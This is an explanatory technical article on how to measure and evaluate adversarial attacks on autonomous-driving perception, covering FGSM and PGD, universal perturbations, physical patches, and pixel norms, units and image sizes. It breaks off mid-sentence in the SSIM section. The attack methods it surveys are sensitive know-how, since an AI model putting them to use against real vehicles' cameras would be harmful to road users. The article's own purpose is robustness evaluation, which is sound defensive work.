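# Measuring the Size of Adversarial Attacks and Evaluating Attacks on Driving Perception

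## What an attack evaluation has to measure

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes its output wrong. In driving, the input is usually a camera image, and the output may be a box around a pedestrian, the position of a lane line, the distance to the car ahead or a steering angle. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too faint for a person to notice can mislead the neural networks that process images. To compare two attacks, or to find out how well a driving system withstands them, an evaluation has to measure both the change the attacker made and its effect.

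An attack evaluation needs one number for how much the input changed, in pixel values, and another for how much the output moved, in metres or degrees. Measuring how the vehicle then behaves on the road is a separate task that takes far more work.

### From camera frame to brakes

A vehicle's front camera captures a frame showing a car stopped in the lane ahead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the chain of separate modules that processes such a frame in the classical design. The perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area, and estimates the positions and speeds of surrounding road users. As part of this work, tracking software matches the box around the stopped car with boxes from earlier frames, so that the car keeps one identity and is assigned a velocity. A prediction module forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds,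 a planning module chooses the vehicle's trajectory, and a control layer turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle then slows, so what the camera captures next depends on how the system responded to this frame.

Perception models differ in what they output. An object detector outputs rectangular boxes, each with a class (car, cyclist, stop sign) and a confidence score. A lane detector outputs lines or curves, a depth model outputs a distance for every pixel, and a mapping model outputs the layout of lanes and kerbs around the vehicle, often as if from above. Classes come from a fixed list, while positions, curves and distances lie on continuous scales. This difference matters a good deal when deciding whether an attack worked. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving AI and found that more than 86% of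 the work targeted perception.

End-to-end models remove some or all of the boundaries between modules. The purest kind maps pixels directly to a driving command. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) attacked a network of this kind, an NVIDIA design that takes one colour image of 160 by 320 pixels and outputs one number, from −1 for left to 1 for right. The network doesn't output object boxes or lane lines, so an evaluator can measure only the steering command. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that other end-to-end models also learn detection, segmentation (a class for every pixel), depth or future occupancy as side tasks. An evaluator can inspect these intermediate outputs as well as the driving command.

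Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that end-to-end designs served only for demonstration. Tesla has since replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system behind its driverless taxis, which is also trained end to end but keeps objects, their attributes and a graph of the road as explicit outputs. Waymo (2026) objects to the pure pixels-to-steering design because it considers that design's decisions too hard to understand. Evaluators therefore have to check which outputs a system has, since they can infer little about them from the label "end-to-end".

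### Adversarial examples and how attackers search for them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term *adversarial example* in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for an input that somebody has altered, usually by very little, so that a model gets it wrong. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation added to it, the model receives x + δ. They searched for the smallest δ that would make the model give an image a label they had chosen.

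Small adversarial perturbations can reduce accuracy more than much larger random noise. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. The network still classified half of the digits correctly under random noise about sixteen times as large, even though a person could hardly read them.

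Most later attacks turn the search round. They fix a budget ε, the largest perturbation that the attacker may use, and look for the most damage within it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, write this in a form that suits any vision task:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(F(x),\, F(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here F is the model, ‖δ‖ is the attack size and D is the output deviation, a distance between the model's outputs before and after the attack. The formula does not specify how to compute ‖δ‖ or D.

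To find a good δ, the attacker can use the gradient, the same quantity with which developers train the network. In training, the gradient shows how to adjust the network's weights so that its error falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, then takes a single step and moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the error:

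$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

with J for the error, θ for the weights and y for the correct answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever a step has carried it outside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also restarted the search from random points, up to 100,000 times for a single image, and the final errors came out close together. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated worse perturbations might exist. FGSM carries no such promise. Its designers wanted speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and an evaluator who runs only FGSM will tend to underestimate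 the damage.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The steering network's image has 153,600 values. If a linear model on that image had weights of magnitude 0.01, changing each value by 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, would shift the output by about 6. If the signs of the changes were random, most of their effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same thing to happen.

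### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An *image-specific* perturbation is computed for one image. To use this kind of attack on a moving vehicle, the attacker needs live access to the camera feed and must compute a new perturbation for every frame. A *universal* perturbation is a single δ that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested this approach on six image classifiers. They used one perturbation per network, shifting no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250, and changed the label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 test images, depending on the network.

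Universal attacks are more convenient than image-specific ones but usually less effective. On the steering network, Wu and colleagues measured an average deviation of 0.48 for their image-specific attack and 0.11 for their universal one, at the same nominal strength. Random noise of that strength moved the steering by 0.002.

With a *patch*, the attacker sets the pixels inside a bounded region freely, without trying to keep the change invisible, and leaves the rest of the image alone. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, printed it as a sticker and put it on a table near a banana. The classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Patches are a natural choice for physical attacks because they can go on a road sign or the back of a lorry, so their size needs a separate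 measure.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. A *gray-box* attacker's knowledge falls between the two. FGSM and PGD need gradients, so in their plain form they need white-box access. A black-box attacker can estimate gradients from repeated queries, or compute the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Attacks often do transfer. For example, the perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network changed the label on more than half of the images for each of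 the other five.

Papers differ on which attacks count as gray-box or black-box. Shen and colleagues classify attacks that need the model's confidence scores as gray-box, while Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, classify them as black-box. An evaluation should therefore state exactly what the attacker could observe. Two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues assume white-box access, which is reasonable for finding the worst case but a poor guide to what someone with a printer and no inside knowledge of the model can do.

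### When an attack has succeeded

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes a correct label to a wrong one, such as from stop sign to speed limit. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of such changes divided by the number of attempts. If the attack is targeted, only a change to the label that the attacker chose in advance counts; if it is untargeted, any wrong label counts.

Steering angles and distances have no such line to cross. Almost any perturbation moves a continuous output slightly, so if every movement counted as a success, random noise would score close to 100%. Wu and colleagues give the example of a steering command that changes from 1.00 to 0.99, which the driver would probably not notice and which Wu and colleagues would not call a success. Their formal condition requires the deviation to exceed the average deviation under random noise, but this threshold is very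 low. At the strength quoted above, the noise average was 0.002, so the harmless shift of 0.01 is five times the threshold and would count as a success. A useful threshold has to come from the driving task, and it depends on the road, since an error that doesn't matter on a straight may be enough to miss a sharp bend.

Deviation also needs a reference point. With recorded drives, the evaluator can compare the model's steering with the human driver's. A live drive has no such record, so Wu and colleagues used the *clean prediction*, which is the model's output on the unattacked frame. They reason that a model whose clean prediction is badly wrong is a hazard even without an attack. That is fair, but such a model still distorts the score, because an attack that pushes a wrong output towards the correct value will count as damage.

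### Three questions, three measurements

What an evaluator should hold fixed depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To find out which attack is stronger, the evaluator keeps the model, the images, the budget and the attacker's access the same and changes only the attack. To find out which model is more robust, the evaluator keeps the images and the budget the same and looks for the most damaging attack on each model. This rarely can be done with a single attack, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

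Whether an attack endangers the vehicle depends on what the vehicle does, which cannot be determined from the perception model alone. Shen and colleagues separate component-level results, which concern one model, from system-level results, which concern the vehicle's behaviour. A detector's failure to see a car may not endanger the vehicle if the car is still too far away to matter for emergency braking, or if the tracker keeps following it through a few missed frames. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that errors can also grow as they pass through the system, because planning and control use perception's outputs with little or no human check. Of the works Shen and colleagues surveyed, 90.5% reported component-level results and only 25.4% tested the system in any form.

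An invented case shows how far apart the answers can lie. Two models, M and N, estimate the distance to the car ahead. An evaluator runs two attacks, A and B, against both, with the same budget and full access, on recorded frames in which the car stands 60 metres away. Under attack the models overestimate the distance by these amounts:

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 12 m | 6 m |
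| Attack B | 2 m | 14 m |

Attack A is the stronger attack on average, causing an error of 9 metres across the two models, compared with 8 for the other attack. An evaluator who therefore used only A to rank the models would prefer N. Using both attacks reverses the ranking. The worst error is 12 metres for M and 14 for N, so M is the more robust model at this budget.

If each model is used in a vehicle that approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h and plans to stop 5 metres behind it, only the vehicle using M crashes, even though M has the better robustness score. Under either attack, N's error shrinks as the car fills more of the image and is gone by 40 metres, which leaves room to brake normally. Under attack A, M's error stays at 12 metres throughout the approach, so the planner aims for a point 7 metres past the other car's rear bumper and the vehicle hits it.

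An evaluator should first measure the input perturbation in a stated norm and unit, at a stated image resolution. Patches and weather effects need separate treatment because a pixel norm describes them badly. The evaluator should then compare attack size with output deviation, and write down the success condition before any results come in. The attacks should run with equal budgets, equal access and comparable computing effort, alongside random noise of the same size. Those that still look serious should go into a closed-loop test, where the vehicle's actions change what the camera records next. The evaluator can then check whether higher earlier scores corresponded to more harm in the driving outcomes.

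## Measuring a change in pixels: norms, units and image size

A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a frame of H by W pixels holds n = 3HW numbers, and so does the perturbation δ. To compare two perturbations, an evaluator has to reduce each to a single attack size, usually with a *norm*, a formula for the length of a list of numbers. This size depends on the norm, the scale of the pixel values and the number of pixels, and some published attack sizes leave at least one of these unclear.

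### L0, L2 and L∞

The L0 norm counts the values that changed. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Take a grey image of four pixels, with values from 0 for black to 255 for white. An attacker raises one pixel by 3 grey levels, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone. The L0 norm is 2, the L2 norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the L∞ norm is 4. Other perturbations of the same image can have the same L2 norm and look quite different:

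| Changes to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −4, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| +2.5, −2.5, +2.5, +2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| +5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The evenly spread perturbation is the largest of the three under L0 and the smallest under L∞. An L∞ budget therefore suits an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, and an L0 budget suits one who changes a few pixels completely. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. For colour images, the evaluator also has to define whether L0 counts pixels or colour values, since repainting one pixel counts as 1 under the first definition and 3 under the second.

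All of these norms can exaggerate a change when the content of an image moves. Shifting a whole frame sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but it changes the values along every edge, often by a lot. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) handles attacks of this kind with a separate budget, the greatest distance any pixel may move, and recommends setting it to about 1% of the image size.

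### Norms that depend on the pattern

Shuffling the values of δ around the image leaves L0, L2 and L∞ unchanged, even if it turns a smooth area of colour into speckle. The *nuclear norm*, however, depends on the arrangement. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, treat each colour channel of the perturbation as a matrix and split it into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a vertical profile and a horizontal profile. The strengths of these patterns are the matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm is their sum, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the L2 norm of that channel of δ.

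Two perturbations of a 2×2 image show the difference:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A and B both have an L0 norm of 4, an L2 norm of 8 and an L∞ norm of 4. A consists of a single pattern, so its singular values are 8 and 0 and its nuclear norm is 8. B combines two patterns of equal strength, so its singular values are both about 5.7 and its nuclear norm is about 11.3.

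Jacob and colleagues used a penalty on the nuclear and Frobenius norms to compute one universal perturbation for all the frames of a video. An attack that limited the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) left flickering noise behind moving objects, whereas the nuclear-norm attack produced more coherent patterns, mostly in the background. Although the nuclear norm works well for shaping a perturbation, it is poorly suited to comparing perturbations across image sizes, because no single divisor corrects for size in every case. As a square image gets larger, the nuclear norm of a uniform change grows in proportion to the image's side, while that of random noise grows with the side to the power 1.5.

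For reporting, Jacob and colleagues used the mean absolute perturbation instead. They summed the absolute changes in the three colour channels before dividing by the number of pixels, so a change of 2 grey levels in every channel gives 6. Averaging over all channel values would give 2.

### Units

Developers rarely feed a network raw values from 0 to 255. They usually rescale them first, and a perturbation of 8 grey levels then takes on a different number:

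| Scale of the pixel values | Size of a change of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 (as in *Joint Adversarial Training*) | 0.063 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.225 | 0.14 |

Many networks also subtract an average brightness before the division. This does not change δ, because it shifts the original and the attacked image equally. The division rescales δ, often using a slightly different standard deviation for each colour. In that case, one budget on the normalised scale corresponds to three different budgets in grey levels.

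The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library from IBM for running attacks and defences, can normalise the images itself. The user supplies the range of the pixel values and the numbers to subtract and divide by, and the toolbox applies these inside the model, so the budget refers to the original scale (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). An evaluator who normalises the images beforehand and still sets ε to 8/255 allows changes of only 1.8 grey levels (0.031 × 0.225 × 255), and the model will look more robust than it is.

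### Image size and RMS pixel change

Suppose an attacker changes every value of an image by 8/255. The L∞ norm is 0.031 whatever the size of the image, but the L2 norm is 0.031 × √n, where n is the number of values. A colour image of 128×128 pixels has 49,152 values, which gives an L2 norm of about 7.0. A colour frame of 1920×1208 pixels, a typical size for a driving camera, has almost seven million values, so the L2 norm rises to about 82.8 even though each pixel has changed by the same amount. An L2 budget of 7.0 therefore allows a change of 8 grey levels across the small image but only about 0.7 across the large one.

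Dividing by √n removes this effect and gives the RMS (root mean square) pixel change:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

It is 8 grey levels for both images. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, wrote this correction into their budget. Optical flow is an estimate of how each point moves from one frame to the next, so their attack perturbs two frames at once. With I pixels per frame and C colour channels, they require

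$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \sqrt{2IC}$$

and an ε of 0.01 then allows an RMS change of 1% of the colour range at any image size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, use the mean square error instead, which is the square of the RMS change. Halving the RMS change therefore divides their number by four.

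Converting to RMS can also expose a mistake in the units. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) attacked two networks that choose between left, straight and right from a 128×128 colour image, with pixel values that they describe as running from 0 to 1. The attack needed an L2 norm of 0.82 to succeed every time against one network, Epoch, and 121.01 against the other, a version of the NVIDIA steering network. Chernikova and colleagues suggest the NVIDIA network is more robust because it is more complex.

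The corresponding RMS changes are 0.9 and 139 grey levels. A change of 139 levels would ruin the picture, yet the paper describes the attacked images for both networks as very similar to the originals, only darker. The figures would fit this description if 121.01 referred to pixel values from 0 to 255. The RMS change would then be about 0.5 grey levels, and the NVIDIA network would be the easier of the two to fool.

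Because RMS averages over the whole image, a small RMS change can hide a large change to a few pixels. On the 1920×1208 frame, an attacker with an RMS budget of 8 grey levels could turn a black square of 47 by 47 pixels white without changing any other pixel. Evaluators should therefore report the L∞ norm alongside the RMS change.

### Why more pixels help the attacker

Equal RMS changes do not make two attacks equally hard to carry out, because a larger image offers the attacker more values to coordinate. For a small perturbation, the output moves by approximately Σ gᵢδᵢ, where the gradient gᵢ is the output's sensitivity to pixel value i. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker's best choice is the FGSM step, a change of ε in every value. With an L2 budget, the best choice is to make each change proportional to its gradient. The largest attainable deviations are then

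$$\text{L}_\infty:\ \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| \approx \epsilon\, n\, g, \qquad\qquad \text{L}_2:\ \epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2} \approx \epsilon \sqrt{n}\; g$$

where g is the typical magnitude of a gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this for the error that a network minimises in training, and the same reasoning covers a steering angle or a distance. They also match budgets across norms: an L∞ budget of ε corresponds to an L2 budget of ε√n, which is the same as an RMS budget of ε. With the budgets matched in this way, the attainable deviation is roughly εng under either norm.

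How fast the deviation grows with n depends on what happens to g as the image gets larger. The table compares the 128×128 image with the 1920×1208 one, which has 142 times as many values:

| Typical gradient g as n grows | Deviation at a fixed L∞ or RMS budget | Deviation at a fixed L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 142 times larger | 12 times larger |
| Shrinks as 1/√n | 12 times larger | Unchanged |
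| Shrinks as 1/n | Unchanged | 12 times smaller |

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed a constant g in their linear model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that developers initialise a layer with smaller weights the more inputs it has, which puts an untrained network in the middle row. They prove this for most common architectures. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary training and after training on PGD attacks, and faded only when they penalised large gradients heavily. The bottom row applies to a system that averages the camera frame down to a fixed size before it reaches the network, because each camera pixel then contributes only a small share of one input value.

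This analysis is first-order, so it is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of image size directly by shrinking the same high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes. Across a range of architectures, including some hardened against attack, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as resolution rose. Forcing a particular wrong label required only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that difference also shrank as resolution rose.

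The cause is still in dispute. According to one family of geometric theories, if images of each class spread widely enough through a space with very many dimensions, almost every image lies close to a boundary between classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which undermines that assumption. They leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible. Either way, an evaluator who compares one model on small images with another on large ones cannot attribute the whole difference to the models, even at equal RMS budgets.

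### Dividing by the image or by the noise

Some evaluators divide the size of the perturbation by the size of the image. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does this in a score called *empirical robustness*, which averages the ratio over the set S of images on which the attack succeeded:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\|x_i^{\mathrm{adv}} - x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

Here x is the original image, xᵃᵈᵛ the attacked one and p the norm, which is L2 by default. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model, because the attacker had to change the image more.

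This ratio is a problem in driving because it depends on the light. A change of 2 grey levels is 1.7% of a daytime image with an RMS value of 120, and 6.7% of a night image with an RMS value of 30. If a model fails at 2 grey levels in both, its empirical robustness is four times higher at night. The ratio also depends on which brightness counts as zero. On a uniform grey image at level 120, the same change is 1.7% on the scale from 0 to 255 but 27% on the scale from −1 to 1, where mid-grey is close to zero.

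Averaging only over successful attacks also ignores how often attacks succeed. Suppose an attack on one model succeeds on 10 of 100 images, with a ratio of 1% each time, and an attack on another model succeeds on all 100, with a ratio of 2%. The second model gets the better score because its average ratio is higher, even though the attack fooled it on every image.

It can still make sense to compare a perturbation with the data. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) call an attack small only if its norm is far below the average norm of a data point. They average over the whole data distribution, so every image has the same divisor and the difference between day and night images does not distort the result. If typical pixel values do not depend on resolution, the average L2 norm grows as √n, so dividing a perturbation's L2 norm by it gives a value proportional to the RMS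 change.

Camera noise is another possible divisor. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 grey level by day and 4 at night, when the camera amplifies a weak signal, the same perturbation looks smaller at night:

| Size of a change of 2 grey levels | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| RMS pixel change | 2 grey levels | 2 grey levels |
| Divided by the RMS value of the image | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Divided by the noise | 2.0 | 0.5 |

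The noise ratio helps an evaluator judge whether a perturbation could pass as ordinary sensor noise. To obtain it, the evaluator has to measure the noise at each light level, for example by filming a still scene repeatedly at the same exposure. An attack with a ratio below 1 can still do harm, because it does far more damage than random noise of the same size. Neither ratio should replace the RMS change in grey levels, which anyone can recompute from the two images.

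### What published budgets mean in grey levels

An L∞ budget of 8/255 is common in work on dense outputs such as segmentation and optical flow. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) used about this value for both in *CosPGD*. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) tried four L∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.02 in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets are about 0.5 to 5 grey levels, and the conversion requires no information beyond that scale.

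Interpreting an L2 budget also requires the image size. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) sets an L2 budget of 100. Over a 2048×1024 colour frame, that allows an RMS change of about 10 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 0.04 grey levels if they run from 0 to 255. The attack is allowed to change only part of the image, so the change within that part can be larger.

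*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which tested 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, gives two different L2 budgets for segmentation. The budget is 64 in the method description and in a figure caption for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but 8/255 in the captions for two other datasets. If 8/255 were a plain L2 norm on a 512×512 colour image, the RMS change would be less than a hundredth of a grey level.

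An L2 budget of 64 allows a larger change per pixel on a smaller image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is an RMS change of 6.5 grey levels on a full Cityscapes frame of 2048×1024 pixels and 18 on a 512×512 image. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes that segmentation models seem slightly more robust to L2 attacks than to L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. Because the budgets were not matched, that difference may come from the sizes of the perturbations and not from the norms.

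Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, compare attacks on object detectors under the condition "L2 ≤ 4/255". They say that they normalise their measures by height, width and number of channels, but do not give the formula. Their results are consistent only with an RMS change. One of their attacks changes 0.5% of the pixels and has an average L2 value of 0.041. If this is an RMS change, the altered values moved by 0.041/√0.005 = 0.58 on average, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is plausible for an attack that repaints a few pixels. If it were a mean square error, they would have moved by 2.9, almost three times the full range. If it were a plain L2 norm, they would have moved by about an eighth of a grey level on a 640×640 image. The budget of 4/255 is therefore an RMS change of 4 grey levels, which corresponds to a plain L2 norm of 17.4 on a 640×640 colour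 image.

### Cropping, resizing and rounding

Software usually crops and resizes the camera image before it reaches the network, and each step can change the size of an attack. Chernikova and colleagues cropped frames of 640×480 pixels to 640×280 and then shrank them to 128×128. Changes to the 200 discarded rows would add to the size of the perturbation at the camera but have no effect on the steering.

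Shrinking an image by averaging preserves some perturbations and removes others. If software averages each 2×2 block of pixels into one, a uniform increase of 8 grey levels stays the same but a fine chequerboard of +8 and −8 disappears, even though both have an RMS change of 8 at the camera. Padding lowers the RMS change without altering the picture. If software shrinks a 1920×1208 frame to 640×403 pixels and adds blank bars to make a 640×640 square, a uniform change of 8 grey levels becomes an RMS change of 6.3 over the whole square.

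The evaluator should measure the perturbation where the attacker acts. Chernikova and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over one of the car's control units and sends false camera messages, so the evaluator would measure the change to the frame in those messages. They computed their perturbations on the 128×128 input instead. This is a sound way to test the network, but many different changes to the camera frame could produce the same 128×128 image.

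Pixel values also have limits. A pixel at 253 can rise by only 2 before it reaches the maximum of 255, so an attack that adds 8 to a bright sky loses most of its perturbation when the software clips the result. Evaluators should measure the perturbation after clipping.

Ordinary image files and many video links use whole numbers from 0 to 255, whereas attack software works with fractions. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) fooled every network they studied with perturbations as small as 0.25 grey levels, which disappear when the image is rounded to whole numbers. Such perturbations are useful for studying the networks, but an attacker could not send them through an 8-bit camera link. Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. The smallest budget used by Schrodi and colleagues was 0.51 grey levels (0.002 on a scale from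 0 to 1), and a change of that size rounds up to 1 grey level, nearly twice the budget. Arnab and colleagues found that perturbations became visible on a screen at around 8 grey levels. Visibility depends on more than the L∞ norm, however, and measures such as LPIPS and SSIM are meant to capture it.

### Budget allowed and size used

An attack may find a perturbation much smaller than its budget. If it searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an *optimized* perturbation, the size of that perturbation is the result. *BlackboxBench* (2023) notes that a fixed budget does not suit black-box attacks that see only the model's final decision, because they start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original.

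Navaratnarajah and colleagues report both the budget and the measured RMS change. They used an existing attack that changes rectangles of pixels to make a detector report objects that were not there. It succeeded in 55.6% of cases with an average RMS change of 3.95 grey levels, almost the whole budget of 4. When they restricted the same attack to the pixels that mattered most for the original detection, it succeeded in 56.4% of cases with an RMS change of 0.74. A table listing only budgets and success rates would make the two versions look practically equal. Any score that divides by attack size, such as adversarial gain, would also depend on which of the two numbers the evaluator used.

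An attack can stay far below its budget if its steps are too few or too short. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* combines the L2 budget of 64 with 20 steps of size 0.1. If each step has an L2 length of 0.1, as in the usual L2 form of PGD, the attack can move the image by at most 2 from its starting point. On a full Cityscapes frame, that is an RMS change of 0.2 grey levels, so a model might appear robust at a budget of 64 when the attack used little of that budget.

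Testing an attack at a single budget can also mislead. In *BlackboxBench*, one black-box method succeeded on 27% of images at a budget of 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255. Reporting success rates at several budgets shows where the rise occurs. For attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, the evaluator can report the median size, counting every failure as larger than any success. This keeps failures in the score, and the median is meaningful as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

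### What to report

A report should let another evaluator recompute the attack size from the original and attacked images. To do so, it has to state the norm and any divisor, the range of the pixel values, the image's height, width and number of channels, where between camera and network the evaluator measured the change, and whether this was after clipping and rounding. It should also give the budget, number of steps and step size beside the sizes the attack actually used, along with the number of failed attempts. A complete entry for an invented test could read: "L∞ budget of 4 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, 40 steps of 0.5, applied to the 1920×1208 colour frame before cropping; after clipping and rounding, median RMS change 3.1 and largest change 4, over 500 frames, with 40 failed attempts included."

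## Measuring patches, weather effects and visibility

Pixel norms work well for measuring attacks that change a whole image slightly. They work badly for a sticker on a road sign, a bank of fog or a few false points in a laser scan. A sticker may completely change the pixels it covers, and fog can shift every pixel by dozens of grey levels while the scene still looks ordinary to a driver. A laser scan has no pixels. For these attacks, an evaluator needs other measures of size and a separate way to judge whether a person would notice anything.

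### Patches

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write an image with a patch as

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x \odot (1 - M) + \xi \odot M$$

The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, ξ is the pattern on the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern can take any value that a pixel can hold, so the L∞ norm tends to be near its maximum for both large and small patches. The attacker is limited instead by the mask, which an evaluator can describe by its area in pixels, the share of the object it covers, its physical dimensions and its placement.

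The area in pixels depends on how far away the camera is. In the pinhole model, which treats the camera as a box with a tiny hole for a lens, an object of width w at distance d appears with a width of

$$p = \frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels, where f is the focal length, also in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and a square sign 0.75 m wide faces the camera. A patch covers a fifth of the sign and changes the pixels beneath it by 100 grey levels (RMS). On a 1920×1208 frame, the numbers are:

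| Distance | Width of sign | Area of patch | Share of sign | RMS change over the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 50 pixels | 500 pixels | 20% | 1.5 grey levels |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 125 pixels | 20% | 0.7 grey levels |
| 45 m | 17 pixels | 56 pixels | 20% | 0.5 grey levels |

As the distance grows from 15 to 45 metres, the patch's pixel area falls ninefold and the RMS change falls to a third, even though the patch on the sign stays the same. A car at 50 km/h covers those 30 metres in about two seconds, which is roughly 65 frames at 30 frames per second. A single pixel count describes only one of these frames, so the evaluator should give the patch's physical size (here about 34 cm square) and the range of distances.

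Pixel area still matters because it determines how much of the pattern reaches the model. A printed detail 1 cm wide spans two thirds of a pixel at 15 metres and less than a quarter of one at 45 metres, where the camera blends it with neighbouring details. Cao and colleagues found that patches trained on images of about 600 pixels did poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more. They attribute this to pedestrians filling less of the larger frames, which makes it harder for the patch to dominate the detection. Their remedy includes a padding step that preserves a person's size in pixels. Two evaluations may therefore test quite different things even if their patches cover the same share of a pedestrian.

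Placement includes the angle to the camera and the position relative to the object. A sign turned 60 degrees away appears half as wide. A patch in the middle of a sign can hide the lettering, while one on the post leaves the whole sign visible. Testing a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place shows how much of the attack's effect comes from covering part of the object.

### SSIM and LPIPS

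Two common scores try to measure how different a pair of images looks. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares them in small windows. For a window with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_xy between the two images, it is

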